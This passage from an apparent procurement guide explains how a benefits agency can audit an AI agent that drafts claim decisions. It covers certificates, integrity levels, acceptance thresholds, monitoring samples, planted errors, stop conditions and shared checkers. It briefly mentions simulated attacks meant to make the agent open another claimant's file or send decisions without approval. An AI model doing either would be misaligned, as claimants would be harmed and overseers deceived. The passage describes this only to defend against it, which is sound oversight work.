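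The agency can't rely on hearing about every change, so it should also run a fixed set of claims every week. If an unannounced update makes the agent fail on 3% of the claims it used to get right, a set of 100 such claims has about a 95% chance of including at least one new failure. A new failure would give the agency a reason to ask the vendor whether anything had changed, though it wouldn't prove that anything had.

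### How to read a certificate

Before it pays for its own tests, the agency should find out what others have already checked. The vendor will probably offer a SOC 2 report, in which an accounting firm gives its opinion on the vendor's controls. The report always covers security, and the vendor can add availability, accurate processing, confidentiality and privacy. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on one date. A Type 2 report also covers whether the controls worked over a period of months, so it is stronger evidence.

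AIUC-1, a newer standard for AI agents from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, covers problems that SOC 2 wasn't designed for, such as harmful outputs and unauthorised actions. Vendors can now get a joint SOC 2 and AIUC-1 assessment, which makes sense because some evidence, such as records of who can change the agent, is relevant to both. But a purchaser still has to read the two results separately, because good control over who can change the agent is no evidence that it calculates a claimant's income correctly.

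Suppose that the benefits vendor sends the agency a joint report with no serious exceptions. The agency should look for these details:

- **Scope.** The auditor examined the vendor's standard product. The agency is buying an added module that reads medical reports, which the auditor never tested.
- **Exclusions.** The report leaves out the company that supplies the underlying model. SOC 2 allows a vendor to exclude a supplier's controls in this way, but the agency would then need separate evidence about the supplier.
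- **Date and version.** The auditor reviewed the controls from January to June and tested version 4.1 of the agent in May. The agency would receive version 4.4, which uses a different model. The evidence about controls may still be useful, but the tests of behaviour need repeating.
- **The customer's duties.** The report assumes that customers will review every draft. If caseworkers approve most drafts without reading them, the certificate's conclusions may not apply to the agency.
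- **Payment.** The vendor chose the auditor and paid for the work.

The report is still useful despite these details. The agency could accept its findings on data security and spend its own money checking the medical module and the new version. It needs the complete report to do this, because a badge on a website omits everything in the list.

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company also arranges insurance for AI agents, which gives it an unusual mix of incentives. Insurers lose money when they underestimate a risk, so they have a reason to want strict tests. But a standard becomes more valuable as more vendors pass it, which is a reason to want easier tests. Insurance also may not cover the harms that matter most to the agency. A claimant who wrongly loses $400 a month may never sue, so the mistake may never cost an insurer anything.

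AI companies have promised under the White House accord to hire external auditors, but this will leave a similar gap because the auditors will examine the developers' controls, not the agency's drafts.

### A contract for the benefits agency

The agency first grades each of the agent's functions using IEEE 1012's four integrity levels. It puts drafts that refuse or cut a benefit at level 3, because a mistake could cost someone their home, though a caseworker still has to approve the draft and the claimant can appeal. Drafts that approve a benefit go at level 2, since an overpayment could leave the claimant in debt. Letters that confirm the arrival of a form go at level 1. If the agent could stop payments by itself, that function would go at level 4. An official outside the project approves the grades, so the project's manager can't quietly lower one to avoid tests.

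The agency then divides the checking:

| | Before acceptance | In use |
|---|---|---|
| **Vendor** | Hands over its test results, including failures, and identifies the exact model, version and tools | Reports changes and incidents, and keeps the old version available during rechecks |
| **Checker** | Derives its own tests from the benefit rules, grades drafts and simulates attacks | Repeats tests after each trigger and grades a monthly sample of approved drafts |
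| **Agency** | Defines a serious error and measures how often its caseworkers make one without the agent | Plants known errors in the queue, tracks appeals and decides whether to suspend |

The agency hires the checker before it chooses a vendor, so the checker can review the testing terms while the agency can still negotiate them. California can likewise require independent checking while it is still deciding whether to approve a project. The checker reports to the chief information officer of the parent department, as California's rule requires, and the project manager doesn't control the checker's budget.

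Assume that the agent costs $2 million a year for three years and that the checker costs 10% to 15% of the contract, or $600,000 to $900,000. This share is an assumption and not a market rate. It falls between the roughly 3% that NASA spent on outside checks of the Shuttle's software and the 30% in Hunt's break-even calculation. At 12.5%, the agency could spend the money like this:

| Work by the checker | Cost over three years |
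|---|---|
| Reviewing the requirements, the contract and the vendor's evidence | $100,000 |
| Acceptance tests, including 1,500 graded drafts | $200,000 |
| Six rechecks after updates, at $40,000 each | $240,000 |
| Grading 50 approved drafts a month | $110,000 |
| Reserve for investigating incidents | $100,000 |
| **Total** | **$750,000** |

Grading the 1,500 acceptance drafts would cost $90,000, at half an hour per draft and $120 an hour. The rest of that budget line would pay for designing the tests and simulating attacks.

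A percentage is a poor way to set the budget, though. If a competitor offered a similar agent for half the price, the checker's budget would halve, even though a wrongful refusal would do just as much harm. The agency should price the tests it needs and use the percentage only to see whether the total is plausible. If it can't afford those tests, it could limit the agent to approvals, which need less checking.

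For acceptance, the agency runs a two-month trial in which the agent drafts decisions on real claims and caseworkers decide them without seeing the drafts. It defines a serious error as a draft that refuses or cuts a benefit that the rules allow. The agent must then meet four conditions:

- The checker finds no more than eight serious errors in a random sample of 1,500 drafts.
- In a separate sample of 300 claims from self-employed people, it finds no more than two.
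- In a separate exercise, caseworkers catch at least 87 of 100 serious errors that the agency has planted.
- The agent fails every attempt to make it open another claimant's file or send a decision without approval.

The first condition extends the 3 ÷ *n* rule to a run with some failures. Eight errors in 1,500 drafts would mean a highest plausible error rate of just under 1%, at 95% confidence. The threshold is demanding, because an agent with a true rate of 0.5% would fail it about one time in three. The vendor should know this before it signs, and the contract should set how many times the vendor can try again. For the self-employed group, two errors in 300 would mean a highest plausible rate of about 2%.

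If caseworkers catch 87 of the 100 planted errors, the agency can be 95% confident that they catch more than 80% of errors like those. If the agent's error rate is at most 1% and caseworkers miss at most 20% of its errors, no more than 0.2% of decisions will be seriously wrong, affecting up to 200 people a year. The true number could be higher, because real errors may be harder to spot than planted ones. The agency should compare the estimate of 200 with its own record. If caseworkers working alone wrongly refuse or cut 400 claims a year, the agent looks like an improvement, but if they make only 100 such mistakes, the tests haven't shown that the agent is good enough.

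The contract also lists what will stop the agent:

| Event | Response |
|---|---|
| The agent opens the wrong person's file or sends a decision without approval | Suspend it for all claims immediately |
| A monthly sample of 50 approved drafts contains three or more serious errors | Stop using it for refusals and cuts until the checker has run a full recheck |
| Caseworkers catch fewer than 80 of 100 planted errors in a quarter | Have caseworkers write refusals and cuts themselves until the agency has fixed the review process |
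| The vendor changes the model without notice | Return to the old version, or suspend the agent until a recheck |

The monthly sample would be slow to reveal a problem. If 5% of approved drafts were seriously wrong, a sample of 50 would have about a 46% chance of triggering the stop in any month. Appeals could reveal the problem sooner if many claimants complained about the same thing, so the agency should send the checker every decision overturned on appeal.

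An official outside the project can suspend the agent, and the project's manager can't restart it until the checker has reported. The contract should also stop fees during any suspension that the vendor's product caused. The agency still needs enough caseworkers to manage without the agent. If the agent saves 20 minutes on each of 2,000 claims a week, a suspension adds about 670 hours of work a week, enough for 18 full-time staff. Managers who can't cover that work will be very reluctant to suspend the agent, even if the contract lets them do it at any time.

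### Sharing a checker

A county with a tenth of the claims and budget couldn't afford this plan. Setting aside 12.5% of a $600,000 contract would give it $75,000 for the checker over three years, but the acceptance tests alone cost $200,000. Ten such counties buying the same agent could pool $750,000. Together they would also be a more important customer, and the vendor might grant them terms it would refuse a single county.

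The checker could run a single test of what the counties have in common, such as how the agent applies state benefit rules and resists attacks. Each county would then run a smaller test with its own records, languages and caseworkers. The different alert thresholds for the Epic sepsis model showed why local testing matters. The counties' contracts must allow them to share results, and they should agree in advance who can order a recheck, because otherwise each may wait for another to pay for it.

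The drawback of pooling is that all ten counties would depend on one checker's judgement. If the checker forgot to test claims from self-employed people, perhaps no county would notice. The counties could reduce this risk by spending part of the pooled money on a second checker that uses different methods.

GSA also planned to add its clause in November to the Multiple Award Schedule, a set of standing contracts from which other agencies can order. This would give small federal offices testing rights they could never have negotiated by themselves. Vendors who build a way for federal customers to test their products can probably offer it to counties at little extra cost, so counties should ask for it.

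Finding a qualified checker may be as difficult as paying for one. In its *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), the British Department for Science, Innovation and Technology counted more than 524 companies in the UK's market for AI assurance, which includes testing, auditing and certification. They contributed about £1.01 billion to the economy in 2024, or less than £2 million each on average. Independent firms made up a relatively small part of the market and faced "numerous barriers to success". The department thought the market could reach £18.8 billion by 2035 if the UK removed the barriers to adopting AI.

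The roadmap treats independent firms as a source of expertise for organisations that lack their own, as most small purchasers do. But the government that published it ended in 2026, so a purchaser shouldn't count on the roadmap's plans going ahead. A group of counties that hired one checker for three years would give that firm steady work and a reason to train people in both benefit rules and AI.
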